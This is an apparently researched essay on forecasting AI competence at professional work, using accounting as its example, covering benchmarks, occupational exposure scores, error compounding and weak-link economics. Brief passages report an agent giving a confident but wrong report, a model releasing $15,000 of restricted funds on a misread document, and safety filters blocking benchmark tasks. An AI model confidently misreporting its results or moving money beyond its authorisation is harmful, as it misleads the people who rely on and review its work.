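The Remote Labor Index records the hours that professionals spent on each project and requires agents to produce the whole product. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with project length, and concluded that time horizons fit the data poorly. Every model failed at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or play-testing a video game. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

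In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho tried AI agents on three of his own work tasks and forecast when they would succeed. He gave AI even odds of rebuilding an interactive economic model as a website by about late 2027, a task that would take someone who knew the model several days. Copying a finished article into two publishing systems takes about two hours, but he gave AI even odds of managing that by mid-2028. These are one person's guesses, but they have AI succeeding at the longer task first.

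Noisy estimates of human time can flatten a curve too, and the MIT times are the raters' own estimates. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to make a slope as steep as METR's as flat as theirs. That seems too large to be the whole explanation, since most of METR's own timings are within a factor of three. They also refitted METR's data without the shortest tasks, and the slope stayed steep. They suspect that the kind of work matters more, since software tasks, unlike most office tasks, tend to have definite answers.

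Another possibility is that length matters within each kind of work but not when all kinds are pooled. If most of the quick projects are in music and most of the long ones are in programming, a model that is bad at music and good at programming will produce a flat curve, even if longer programming jobs are harder than shorter ones. The Remote Labor Index can't test this well because even its best agent succeeded on only 38 projects, spread over 23 categories. The MIT data allow a better check, because the study fitted separate curves for 22 job families. About half of the curves sloped clearly downward, and all of those were much flatter than METR's. In the other families, length had no detectable effect.

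For business and financial operations, the family that includes accountants, the slope was about 0.05 per doubling of human time. For personal care and service, it was about 0.12. If success rose at the average pace in both, the doubling time would be 1.8 months for the first and 3.9 months for the second. In legal work, success rose slightly with task length, though the slope was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the formula would give a negative doubling time.

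Even so, the full monthly close may be harder for AI than a single reconciliation. Its steps depend on one another, and a prompt that supplies all the facts removes that dependence. An accounting test that kept the steps dependent on one another might well find a steep slope, in which case a time horizon would be a reasonable measure. Checking the slope first takes little work and could keep a forecast from being wrong by years.

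### How the tests compare with the general index

The Epoch Capabilities Index predicts fairly well which models will do best on professional work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led both the index and GDPx, a newer and much harder test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose because they expect frontier models to matter most there (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, a gap that could easily be chance on 206 tasks. Both models also lost points when their safety filters blocked tasks in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, so the ranking partly reflects how cautious each company is.

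The index is less helpful for comparing models with similar scores. In October, it put Fable 5.1 three points behind GPT-6 Astra and level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mantell and Stewart. On Epoch AI's own office tasks, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for first, so an employer choosing between them would learn little from the index. SemiAnalysis found that even GPT-6.2 Astra, the overall leader on GDPx, was weak at software engineering.

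The index is much worse at predicting pace. On the MIT tasks, the odds of a usable answer rose by a factor of about 1.6 between mid-2024 and the autumn of 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of an acceptable project rose about sevenfold in less than a year after that. The periods differ, and the better set-up improved results on the freelance projects, but the gap is large, and the general index's fitted trend is 14 points a year across both periods. A forecaster extending that trend could expect AI to improve at professional work slowly or very fast, depending on which test they used to convert index gains into gains on professional work.

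Differences between professions are harder to measure because they also depend on the test. In the MIT study, success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, with business and financial operations at 55.6%. Repair scored highest because the study kept only the written part of each job, so raters scored tasks a model can do, such as drafting a maintenance report. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, which is some of the best evidence that a general trend carries over to many professions, at least for short written answers.

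The differences look much larger on whole projects. The first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index matched professionals at some audio editing and logo design, but mostly failed at architecture and game development, where they couldn't check their work visually. GDPx tests finance directly, but only with difficult tasks. By default, a model gets credit for a finance or legal task only if it gets everything right, and SemiAnalysis calls both fields extremely difficult. SemiAnalysis gave partial credit for these tasks in a second ranking, because all-or-nothing scores gave too little information to tell the models apart.

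## How benchmark scores are translated into occupations

Tests built from professional work are expensive to make, and they include few or no tasks for most occupations. Researchers who want an estimate for every occupation therefore start from a standard description of each job and judge how much of it overlaps with what AI can do, which gives an exposure score. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) note in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on frameworks of this kind. The scores separate desk work from manual work fairly well, but they are much worse at telling one desk job from another, as a forecast about accountants would require.

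### How O\*NET describes a job

O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, describes occupations by their tasks, abilities and skills. Version 30.2 lists 18,796 occupation-task pairs across 923 occupations, and surveys of workers record how relevant each task is and how often people do it. O\*NET also rates occupations on 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, scoring each ability's importance on a scale up to 5 and its level on a scale up to 7. Its 35 "skills", which include mathematics, negotiation and active listening, are much broader than a professional skill such as closing a company's books.

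An exposure score can connect AI to an accountant through any of these lists. A score based on abilities treats the accountant's job as a mixture of arithmetic, reading and reasoning in certain proportions, and leaves out specific work such as ledgers. A score based on tasks includes that work, but somebody has to judge AI on thousands of one-sentence task descriptions.

### From benchmarks to abilities to jobs

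The best-known score that goes through abilities is the AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE). Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, began with ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and abstract strategy games. They surveyed gig workers about how closely each application relates to each of the 52 abilities, and turned the answers into numbers $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The exposure of ability $j$ is the sum over the ten applications, and the score of occupation $k$ is a weighted average over its abilities:

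$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j \, L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}$$

Here $L_{jk}$ is the level of the ability that the occupation requires and $I_{jk}$ its importance, each divided by its scale maximum. The denominator keeps jobs that need many abilities from scoring high for that reason alone. Without it, surgeons had the third-highest exposure of any occupation and physicists the fourth, although surgeons also depend on physical and sensory abilities that have little to do with AI. The score depends mostly on cognitive abilities. Seamans (2024) points out that meat packers need much the same dexterity as surgeons but rank at the 2nd percentile, because problem-solving matters far less in their job.

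The formula contains no measure of how well AI performs. The 2018 version tracked progress on benchmarks between 2010 and 2015, but the 2021 version dropped this. Recalculating the score today from the same survey would give the same exposure for each ability, however much AI had improved since.

As a simplified example of the method, suppose the accountant's job needs only two abilities, number facility (doing arithmetic quickly and correctly) and problem sensitivity (noticing that something is wrong or about to go wrong). Suppose also that a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark replace the ten applications. All the numbers are illustrative.

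| Ability | Relatedness to maths test | Relatedness to reading test | Exposure $A_j$ | Importance | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number facility | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 4.2 of 7 | 0.48 |
| Problem sensitivity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 of 5 | 3.5 of 7 | 0.40 |

Her score is

$$\frac{1.0 \times 0.48 + 0.6 \times 0.40}{0.48 + 0.40} = 0.82$$

On its own this number means nothing. As *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, the published scores are standardised so that the average occupation gets 0, and a score only places a job relative to other jobs. Small changes to the inputs move it by very different amounts:

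| Change | Accountant's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Required level of problem sensitivity doubles, from 3.5 to 7 | 0.75 |
| Survey puts the maths test's relatedness to problem sensitivity at 0.8, not 0.2 | 1.09 |
| Problem sensitivity has no benchmark and counts as zero | 0.55 |
| Problem sensitivity has no benchmark and drops out of the average | 1.00 |

Doubling an O\*NET rating has little effect because the score is an average of the two abilities' exposures, so it always lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The survey answers matter more because they change the values being averaged. A missing benchmark is the most serious problem. Counting it as zero means assuming that AI is no help in noticing a wrong balance, and leaving it out means assuming that AI helps with that as much as with arithmetic. Nobody has evidence for either assumption, and the second gives a score nearly twice as high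 as the first.

In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) recalculated their occupational exposure scores using only language modelling, one of the ten AI applications in the original scores. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, but accountants and auditors, who had ranked eighth, dropped out of the top 20, and college teachers took 14 of the 20 places. The correlation can be nearly perfect even when the order of white-collar jobs changes a good deal, because it covers every job from lifeguard to lawyer.

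### Adding the progress of benchmarks

A forecast needs a score that changes over time. *Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) proposes a measure called Benchmark-based AI Occupational Exposure, which links trends in benchmark scores for language, reasoning and vision to the 52 abilities and then to occupations. One simple way to do this is to multiply each relatedness number by the best model's score on the benchmark. If the maths score rises from 50% to 90% in a year and the reading score from 60% to 70% (again illustrative), the accountant's exposure rises from 0.43 to 0.69.

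About nine-tenths of that rise comes from the maths test. Part of the rise is in problem sensitivity, whose exposure goes from 0.34 to 0.46, although nobody has tested whether the models notice wrong balances. When both benchmarks reach 100%, the score stops at 0.82, the value from the original calculation, and can't change after that even if AI's ability to close the books does.

This calculation also treats a point on the maths test as worth the same as a point on the reading test. Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, thought that such scores could not be added up, so they built a framework that doesn't add them. It connects 59 generic work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and the abilities to 328 benchmarks. Annotators marked which abilities each task requires, in several rounds to bring their answers closer together. For each benchmark, the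 researchers counted how many documents in an archive of AI news and papers mentioned it between 2008 and 2018, and used these counts as a measure of research activity in place of the scores. Because both links are tables of numbers, one can also run the calculation backwards to see which kinds of AI research would be most relevant to an auditor's work.

The drawback, as the paper acknowledges, is that activity can rise without much progress. Activity on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rose steadily over those years, even though software could already read the digits almost perfectly.

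The Epoch Capabilities Index would avoid the problem of units, but it is a single number. If it replaced the two benchmark scores in the accountant's formula, both abilities would improve in proportion, as would every ability in every other job, and the mapping would add no information to the aggregate trend.

### Rating tasks directly

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues skipped abilities and rated O\*NET's tasks one by one. The question for each task is whether access to a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. According to Mouchel and colleagues, the answer puts the task in one of four classes:

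- E0: no such saving is possible.
- E1: a general-purpose model can deliver the saving by itself.
- E2: the saving needs additional software built around the model.
- E3: the saving depends on the model's ability to handle images.

The most widely used version uses task labels from GPT-4. E1 tasks count as 1, E0 tasks as 0, and E2 and E3 tasks as $\delta$, which the paper set at one half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, and newer versions weight each task by the share of working time it takes. The paper calls the half-weight score β, and also reports α, which ignores E2 tasks, and γ, which counts them in full.

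The choice of $\delta$ greatly affects accounting's exposure score. Suppose an accountant spends 40 hours on a monthly close. She spends eight drafting explanations from figures she already has (E1), 24 working in the ledger and banking systems (E2), and eight questioning colleagues and checking the result before anyone signs it (E0). Her exposure is $0.2 + 0.6\,\delta$, or 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 when $\delta$ is 0, 0.5 or 1.

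Mouchel and colleagues found the same sensitivity across the American workforce. They had seven open-weight models rate all the tasks again, with a rubric updated for the AI agents of 2026, and counted the workers in occupations with a score above 0.5:

| Credit for tasks that need extra software or vision (δ) | 2023 ratings, millions of workers | 2026 ratings, millions of workers |
|---|---|---|
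| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The newer models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with 41% for GPT-4, but most of them put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did. Whether the newer ratings show more or less exposure therefore depends on $\delta$. No data can settle the value of $\delta$, because it expresses how much credit to give today for software that somebody might build later.

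The scores also depended on the instructions. The number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million when the models also received news and research about AI, a description of the occupation's working conditions, and an instruction to find the step that takes up most of the task's time. After a further adjustment to match recorded use of Claude, court reporters scored 0.21, down from 0.96 in the 2023 ratings, and paralegals scored 0.86, up from 0.53.

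Changing the rater can have an even larger effect. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between raters, and agreement on individual tasks was as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the same study, adds that one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another 51%. Accountants were among the occupations the models disagreed about most sharply, with Claude 4.5 rating them highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 much less so. The researchers object that the whole approach is circular because the technology being studied also does the measuring.

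AI raters don't always diverge this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether reinforcement learning could train a model to do them, and the occupation scores from its three AI raters each had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the 2023 score. Perhaps that rubric leaves less to interpretation than a guess about how much time a tool would save. But the close match is odd, because the two scores are meant to measure different things. It suggests that both mostly reflect how much of a job is done at a desk.

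### Text similarity and tests of each skill

The AI Occupational Capability Index needs no raters. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada (2025), in *AI-OCI*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and other commercial models to describe what current AI can do, and ended up with 338 capabilities. A language model then converted each capability and each O\*NET task into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. The index finds the capability nearest to each task and averages the similarities over the $n$ tasks of the occupation:

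$$\text{AI-OCI} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \max_{c} \, \cos(z_t, z_c)$$

Here $z_t$ and $z_c$ are the embeddings of the task and the capability, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. To save computation, the search covers only the group of capabilities that best fits the task.

Similar wording shows that a task and a capability concern the same thing, but not whether AI can do the task or how often. "Explain why profit fell" would closely match a capability like "writes explanations of financial results" whether or not the explanations are correct. Architects are among the index's 20 highest-scoring occupations, yet the first agents that Mazeika and colleagues tested on freelance projects mostly failed at architecture. The index's 0.62 correlation with AIOE is weak confirmation of its accuracy, since the researchers chose their embedding model partly for its agreement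 with AIOE.

A more direct approach is to test models on each O\*NET skill. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) wrote 263 text tasks covering all 35 skills and gave them to four models. Each answer was scored out of ten, and a skill's Skill Automation Feasibility Index is its average score across tasks and models, rescaled to a maximum of 100. Mathematics scored highest at 73.2, followed by programming at 71.8. Active listening scored lowest at 42.2, just below reading comprehension at 45.5.

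The scoring undermines the result because it never checks whether an answer is right. To avoid having one AI model grade another, Jadhav and Danve used a program that awards points for length, structure and words that signal reasoning. Models scored 53 on easy tasks and 61 on hard ones, which the researchers attribute to hard questions drawing longer answers. The low mark for reading comprehension probably has a similar cause, because a good answer to "which two passages contradict each other?" can be a single line. Jadhav and Danve interpret the pattern as an "inversion", in which models do worst on the skills that matter most in jobs where people use AI. The correlation behind this is −0.20 over 35 skills, which could easily be chance.

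Testing models on the skills is still better than asking for opinions about them. If the graders know the work, testing would produce actual success rates, which none of the other scores include.

### Experts and licensing tests

The OECD tried assessing AI with tasks from the exams that qualify people for an occupation. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes a 2022 exercise in which 12 computer scientists judged whether AI could carry out 13 tasks from German and American tests, for jobs including dental assistant, cosmetologist and product designer. Their average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% depending on the task. A majority agreed that AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five, and the group split on the other four.

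The experts differed almost as much as the AI raters did. One averaged 30% confidence across all 13 tasks, and another averaged 73%. The more sceptical one, José Hernández-Orallo, had helped build the framework of 14 abilities and 328 benchmarks. Most of the tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. In cosmetology, a briefly described manicure got 35%, and a chemical wave described in detail got 19%. The manicure may be easier, but Kalamova suggests that a short description can also hide what makes a task hard. If so, O\*NET's one-sentence tasks would look easier than they are.

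The OECD then asked the same experts to rate AI on the separate capabilities that nine of the tasks require, such as natural language understanding or fine motor skills, using a scale from the consultancy McKinsey. They found the categories vague and the levels confusing, and for some tasks the results moved in a different direction from their earlier ratings. This casts doubt on scores that link AI to occupations through abilities, such as AIOE, which depends on the same sort of judgment, made by gig workers. The experts gave their ratings before ChatGPT's release, so the ratings are out of date, but the difficulties they had would be much the same today.

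### How far the scores agree with each other and with use

These scores don't all rank occupations alike. AI-OCI has a correlation of 0.64 with the 2023 GPT-4 ratings, 0.22 with a score that matches job descriptions to AI patents, and −0.50 with Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates of automation risk. According to the AI company Cohere (2026), individual scores are often weakly or even negatively correlated with one another, which it takes as a sign that they capture different things.

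Comparing the scores with how people use AI is a better test, though it is hard to do cleanly. Anthropic publishes a measure of how much people use Claude for each O\*NET task, and the 2023 ratings have a correlation of 0.64 with this measure across occupations. But the measure is not independent of the ratings, because it counts a task as used only if its 2023 rating was at least 0.5. The comparison therefore can't reveal tasks that people use Claude for but that had lower ratings.

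Mouchel and colleagues avoided this by looking only at tasks above that cut-off. They calculated the chance that a task people do with Claude has a higher score than one they don't, counting ties as half. For the 2023 ratings, this was 77% across all tasks but 54% among tasks above the cut-off, barely better than chance. For the newer ratings, it was 64% to 67% among tasks above the cut-off. Nearly all of an accountant's tasks happen at a desk, so the 2023 ratings would be little help in predicting which of them AI will do first.

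Exposure scores are even more weakly linked to what workers report in surveys. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined several exposure measures into one corrected score and found a rank correlation of 0.28 with workers' own reports of using AI across 333 occupations. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that workers in more exposed occupations report using AI more, even within the same broad class of job. But controlling for workers' use of three other workplace technologies removed about a third of the effect, which suggests that exposure scores partly measure how computerised a job already is.

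Observed use is also an imperfect measure. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared eleven measures across 22 broad groups of occupations. Those built from Claude data correlated above 0.85 with one another, but only 0.43 to 0.79 with measures from Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and a population survey. A score that closely matches use among Claude's users may therefore be a poor match for the whole workforce.

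### What a list of tasks leaves out

Every score that starts from O\*NET is based on a list of written entries about a job. Much of what an accountant knows isn't on that list because it is tacit, meaning that people use it without writing it down and often couldn't write it down if they tried. An accountant may know that one supplier always invoices late, or that a certain manager describes every overspend as a timing difference. The OECD's experts ran into this gap when they asked what hair type the chemical wave was for and what object the product designer was supposed to model. Their ratings depended on the answers, which the test descriptions didn't include.

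O\*NET also doesn't record how tasks depend on one another. In the monthly close, reconciling the bank account might turn up a payment with no invoice, which changes the expenses and therefore the explanation of why profit fell. On the list, these are separate entries with separate scores. Cohere reports that the order in which exposed tasks occur matters about as much as how many there are. A job of ten sequential steps, five of which AI can do, has an exposure of 0.5 whatever their order. But the work changes hands once if those five steps come first and nine times if they alternate with the steps that need a person, and each time somebody has to check and explain what has been done so far.

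### What an exposure score can forecast

Exposure scores are useful for deciding where to look. The 2023 ratings separate physical tasks from other tasks 82% of the time, by the same kind of calculation as for Claude use, and the updated ratings do better. A forecaster can reasonably expect AI to reach accountants before roofers. The classes also help because a large share of E2 tasks means progress depends on someone connecting the model to the ledger, which a higher benchmark score won't do.

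Exposure scores can't be used to predict when AI will reach a given skill level. Except in versions that build in benchmark trajectories, they have no time axis, and they include no success rate or task length to compare with a time horizon. Even the highest possible score doesn't mean the accountant will be replaced. If AI halved the time for every task in the close, her exposure would be 1, but she would still work 20 hours on it instead of 40. A 45% saving on every task would leave her exposure at 0, although the close would then take only 22 hours. A low score doesn't rule out use either, since 12% of the tasks that people demonstrably do with Claude were rated unexposed in the updated ratings without Claude data.

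Benchmark scores are even less directly connected to employment. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI replaces workers or helps them, and the record so far supports their caution. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the shares of American workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. Among occupations that Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada's index rates as closely aligned with AI, marketing managers and fashion designers had strong growth in wages and employment between 2021 and 2024, while order clerks and medical transcriptionists stagnated or declined.

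## Why ability at tasks is not competence at a job

Suppose an AI system can do each task on an accountant's list most of the time. Whether a finance manager could sign its accounts without redoing them depends on how its errors combine over the whole process of closing the books. An average over separate tasks, such as an exposure score, doesn't measure this.

### How errors combine over a close

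If a monthly close had 20 steps, each using the results of earlier ones, and errors were independent, the whole close would be correct 36% of the time at 95% success per step and 82% of the time at 99%. Even at 99%, the chance of twelve correct closes in a row would be only 9%. To get 95% of closes right, the system could make at most about one error per 390 steps.

Raising a system's success rate on a given step from 95% to 99% may take a long time. It would take about ten months at the pace of METR's software tasks, and more than four and a half years at the pace that Mertens and colleagues measured on written office tasks.

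People make mistakes too, and offices cope by checking. Suppose a check after each step catches a share $c$ of the errors, and someone then fixes them. If $p$ is the chance of getting a step right the first time and $n$ is the number of steps, then

$$\text{chance that the whole close is right} = \left[1 - (1-p)(1-c)\right]^n$$

With $p$ at 95% and a check that catches four errors in five, each step ends up right 99% of the time, and the close succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%. Cutting the system's own error rate from 5% to 1% would have the same effect.

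Some accounting steps, such as the bank reconciliation, have excellent checks, while others, such as estimating unpaid customer debts, have almost none. If 15 of the 20 steps have the check and five have none, the close succeeds 67% of the time, and more than half of the remaining errors come from those five steps.

A reviewer can also miss an error because the work looks fine. *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on office tasks, describes an agent that had to look up the contract dates of three employees in a fraud investigation and file an alert about those whose contracts expired before the end of 2025. It found all three dates, recovered from a rejected entry, and reported fluently and confidently, but the result was wrong. Using a second AI model as the reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge probably did.

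### Why separate success rates cannot simply be multiplied

The 36% figure assumes that errors are independent. The same average success rate per step can produce very different results (illustrative figures again):

| Pattern of errors over 20 steps | Average success per step | Closes that are entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall at random | 95% | 36% |
| Every step fails in one month out of 20, and none fails in the others | 95% | 95% |
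| One step fails every month, and the other 19 never do | 95% | 0% |

In real results, the criteria a model meets are strongly clustered by task. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from the monthly close, such as reconciling accounts and calculating accruals. Mercor, which sells expert-written training data and tests, built the benchmark with Ramp, which sells finance software. Accounting experts invented ten companies, with ledgers and contradictory documents, and wrote a median of ten pass-or-fail criteria per task. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. If its chance of meeting each criterion were independent of the others, it would have met all ten on about 0.3% of tasks. It gave a fully correct answer in 9.5% of its attempts, because a model that interprets a task correctly tends to meet most of its criteria.

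Each model also tried each task eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol was fully correct in 8.4% of single attempts. If every attempt had an independent 8.4% chance of success, it would have solved about half of the tasks at least once and almost none all eight times. It actually solved 17.9% at least once and 2.6% every time. On 58% of the tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt. Retrying therefore does little to fix most of these failures, and a model's average score might rise entirely through gains on tasks it could already sometimes do.

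### The last skill to arrive

In the table's bottom row, improving the other 19 steps achieves nothing. The same holds over time: if the close needs $k$ skills and skill $i$ reaches the professional standard at date $T_i$, the whole close reaches it at

$$T_{\text{job}} = \max(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_k)$$

An aggregate trend can at best predict when a typical skill will arrive. Suppose arrival dates are normally distributed around that typical date with a standard deviation of 18 months. If a job requires five skills, the last one arrives on average 21 months after the typical date, and if it requires 20, the last arrives 34 months after. A spread of that size is plausible, since METR found computer use about two years behind software. A forecaster could extrapolate the aggregate perfectly and still miss the date of full competence by years, because the aggregate doesn't include an estimate of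 the spread.

There is some evidence about which accounting skills AI will acquire last. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets and sorted their errors by cause. For the 12 Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the failed attempts came from misreading the instructions or a lack of professional judgment, and 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For eight weaker agents, the split was 52% and 47%. The stronger agents failed less often overall, but the study found that they were no better at avoiding misreadings and errors of judgment. One common mistake was paying staff a full month's salary twice a month.

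Benchek and colleagues found much the same among the three best models on their test. Faulty reasoning caused 59% to 79% of the failures they examined, and none came from misusing a tool. Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. In seven of 74 cases, a model calculated a correct intermediate figure, then dropped or contradicted it. Ramp's purpose-built set-up raised scores by only 1.2 points on average, so better software around the model would probably not have fixed these errors.

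The slowest-improving skill may also be missing from the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained, and Benchek and colleagues removed 24 candidate tasks where the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification. An accountant who can't tell when to phone the warehouse manager will eventually record a transaction that never happened, and scores on the remaining tasks don't measure the ability to know when to ask.

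### Weak links in economics

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model formalizes this argument. It treats output as the product of the quality of each step, $Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$, so one very bad step ruins the rest. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* illustrates the idea with a drummer who is mostly on the beat. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which David Autor concludes that when machines improve some steps, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

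Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the others. To see the effect, suppose the accountant splits 40 hours equally over four tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it. Her output is $10^4 = 10{,}000$. If a machine takes over one task, she can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three, and their combined quality rises from 1,000 to 2,370. Output therefore goes up as long as the machine's quality is above 4.2, less than half of hers. The requirement rises with every task she hands over:

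| Tasks she still does | Her hours on each | Machine quality needed to take over the next task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |

On this account, a firm automates the first task early, using a mediocre machine. It automates the last task only when the machine does it better than a person who spends her whole week on it. A firm that also counts her salary would automate sooner, but the last task would still be harder to automate than the first. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another.

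Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the weak-link idea to whole economies with a less extreme formula:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad \sigma < 1$$

Here $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$, and $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With two tasks and $\sigma = 1/2$, each producing 1 unit, $Y$ is 0.5. Raising one task's output tenfold brings $Y$ to 0.91, and making it infinite brings $Y$ only to 1, because the other task limits the total. In their fastest simulation, where AI makes the whole economy improve the way the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, and only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

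Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, argues that automation will come much earlier than Jones allows, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the divide between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The formula can't settle the dispute because it takes as given the dates when machines master the remaining tasks, and those dates are what a forecaster of accounting wants to know.

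### Reorganising the work around the missing part

A firm can change the steps of a job, which the weak-link argument treats as fixed. If nobody can build a system that chases suppliers for missing invoices, the company can refuse to pay any invoice that doesn't arrive through its portal, which removes most of the chasing. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a related choice, in which a firm lets AI run several consecutive steps as a chain to save the effort of handing work back and forth. In the model, this saving can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better.

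Suppose a person would do a step in ten minutes, but passing her the file and taking it back takes 30 minutes, while the AI's version needs 20 minutes of repairs at the end. The firm saves 20 minutes by leaving the step to the AI. Demirer and colleagues find this pattern in existing data, where AI is more likely to perform a step if it also performs the neighbouring ones. Accounting firms are starting to divide the close along these lines. Ramp sells software that assigns each item on the checklist to an employee or an agent and names a reviewer. It quotes one accounting firm's president as saying that this cuts the time for a close by up to half for some clients.

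Reorganisation has limits when the person doing the hard part needs to know what happened in the easy part. Garicano, Li and Wu, whose 2026 book *Messy Jobs* is a source for the Chicago Booth Review article *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that people have to perform together. An accountant who explains why profit fell relies on the oddities she noticed while reconciling accounts. If an agent does the reconciling, she may have to go through much of it again. So the reply to the weak-link argument works best for steps that a firm can separate cleanly or remove. It also changes the forecasting question from when AI can do an accountant's job to how many hours of an accountant's time closing the books will still take.

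### Tests on a company's books

Most benchmarks give the model a fresh start on every task, but an accountant begins each month with the balances from the previous one. In AccountingBench, a 2025 benchmark by the company Penrose, models kept the books of a real software company for a year, carrying their balances forward each month. Penrose compared these balances with those of a certified public accountant. According to the trade publication ifa, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant after the first month's close. As the year went on, errors built up until balances were more than 15% off, or roughly half a million dollars.

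If the models had added a new 1% error every month, the gap after a year would have been about 12%. The actual gap was larger, which suggests that early errors caused later ones. The models are now more than a year old, so the size of the drift is out of date. But a one-month test would have missed the drift, and none of the newer accounting tests described here covers a full year.

*Finch* (2026) links tasks on a smaller scale, combining 384 of them into 172 finance and accounting workflows with the messy spreadsheets companies use. GPT-5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of the workflows when people judged the results. Workflows average just over two tasks each, so a model would get that pass rate if it completed each task about 65% of the time, independently of the others.

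Newer models have become extremely good at shorter accounting tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a Mercor study in which 12 CPAs with about five and a half years' experience averaged about 37% on simplified versions of four APEX scenarios. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most human attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

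This doesn't prove that AI can close the books, and Barton doesn't read it that way. Mercor designed the tasks to catch models out, with hidden traps in which one overlooked figure could ruin the score, and the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company. Still, the human result is striking, because people with similar experience produce acceptable accounts every month in real firms. They have review, familiarity and time, which a test of one person's unaided accuracy doesn't capture. When independent experts redid 20 of the full APEX tasks, they disagreed with the reference answers on only three of 276 criteria.

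On wider tests, progress looks slower. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tests models on 101 tasks, from classifying transactions to the month-end close. In April 2026, ERP News' *AI Still Falls Short of End-to-End Accounting, Despite Benchmark Gains* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 79.2% and that models still struggled with complex, multi-step work. Late in the year, DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) listed GPT-6.2 Astra, which is near the top of the general index, at 78.2%, one task fewer than the April leader. Faulty or ambiguous tasks may be holding scores below 100%, but if they aren't, general gains since April have barely improved results on the hardest fifth of this test. Digits, another vendor, now says any frontier model can categorise transactions with human-level accuracy, and competes on whether its software helps finish the close.

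### Why employment can move differently

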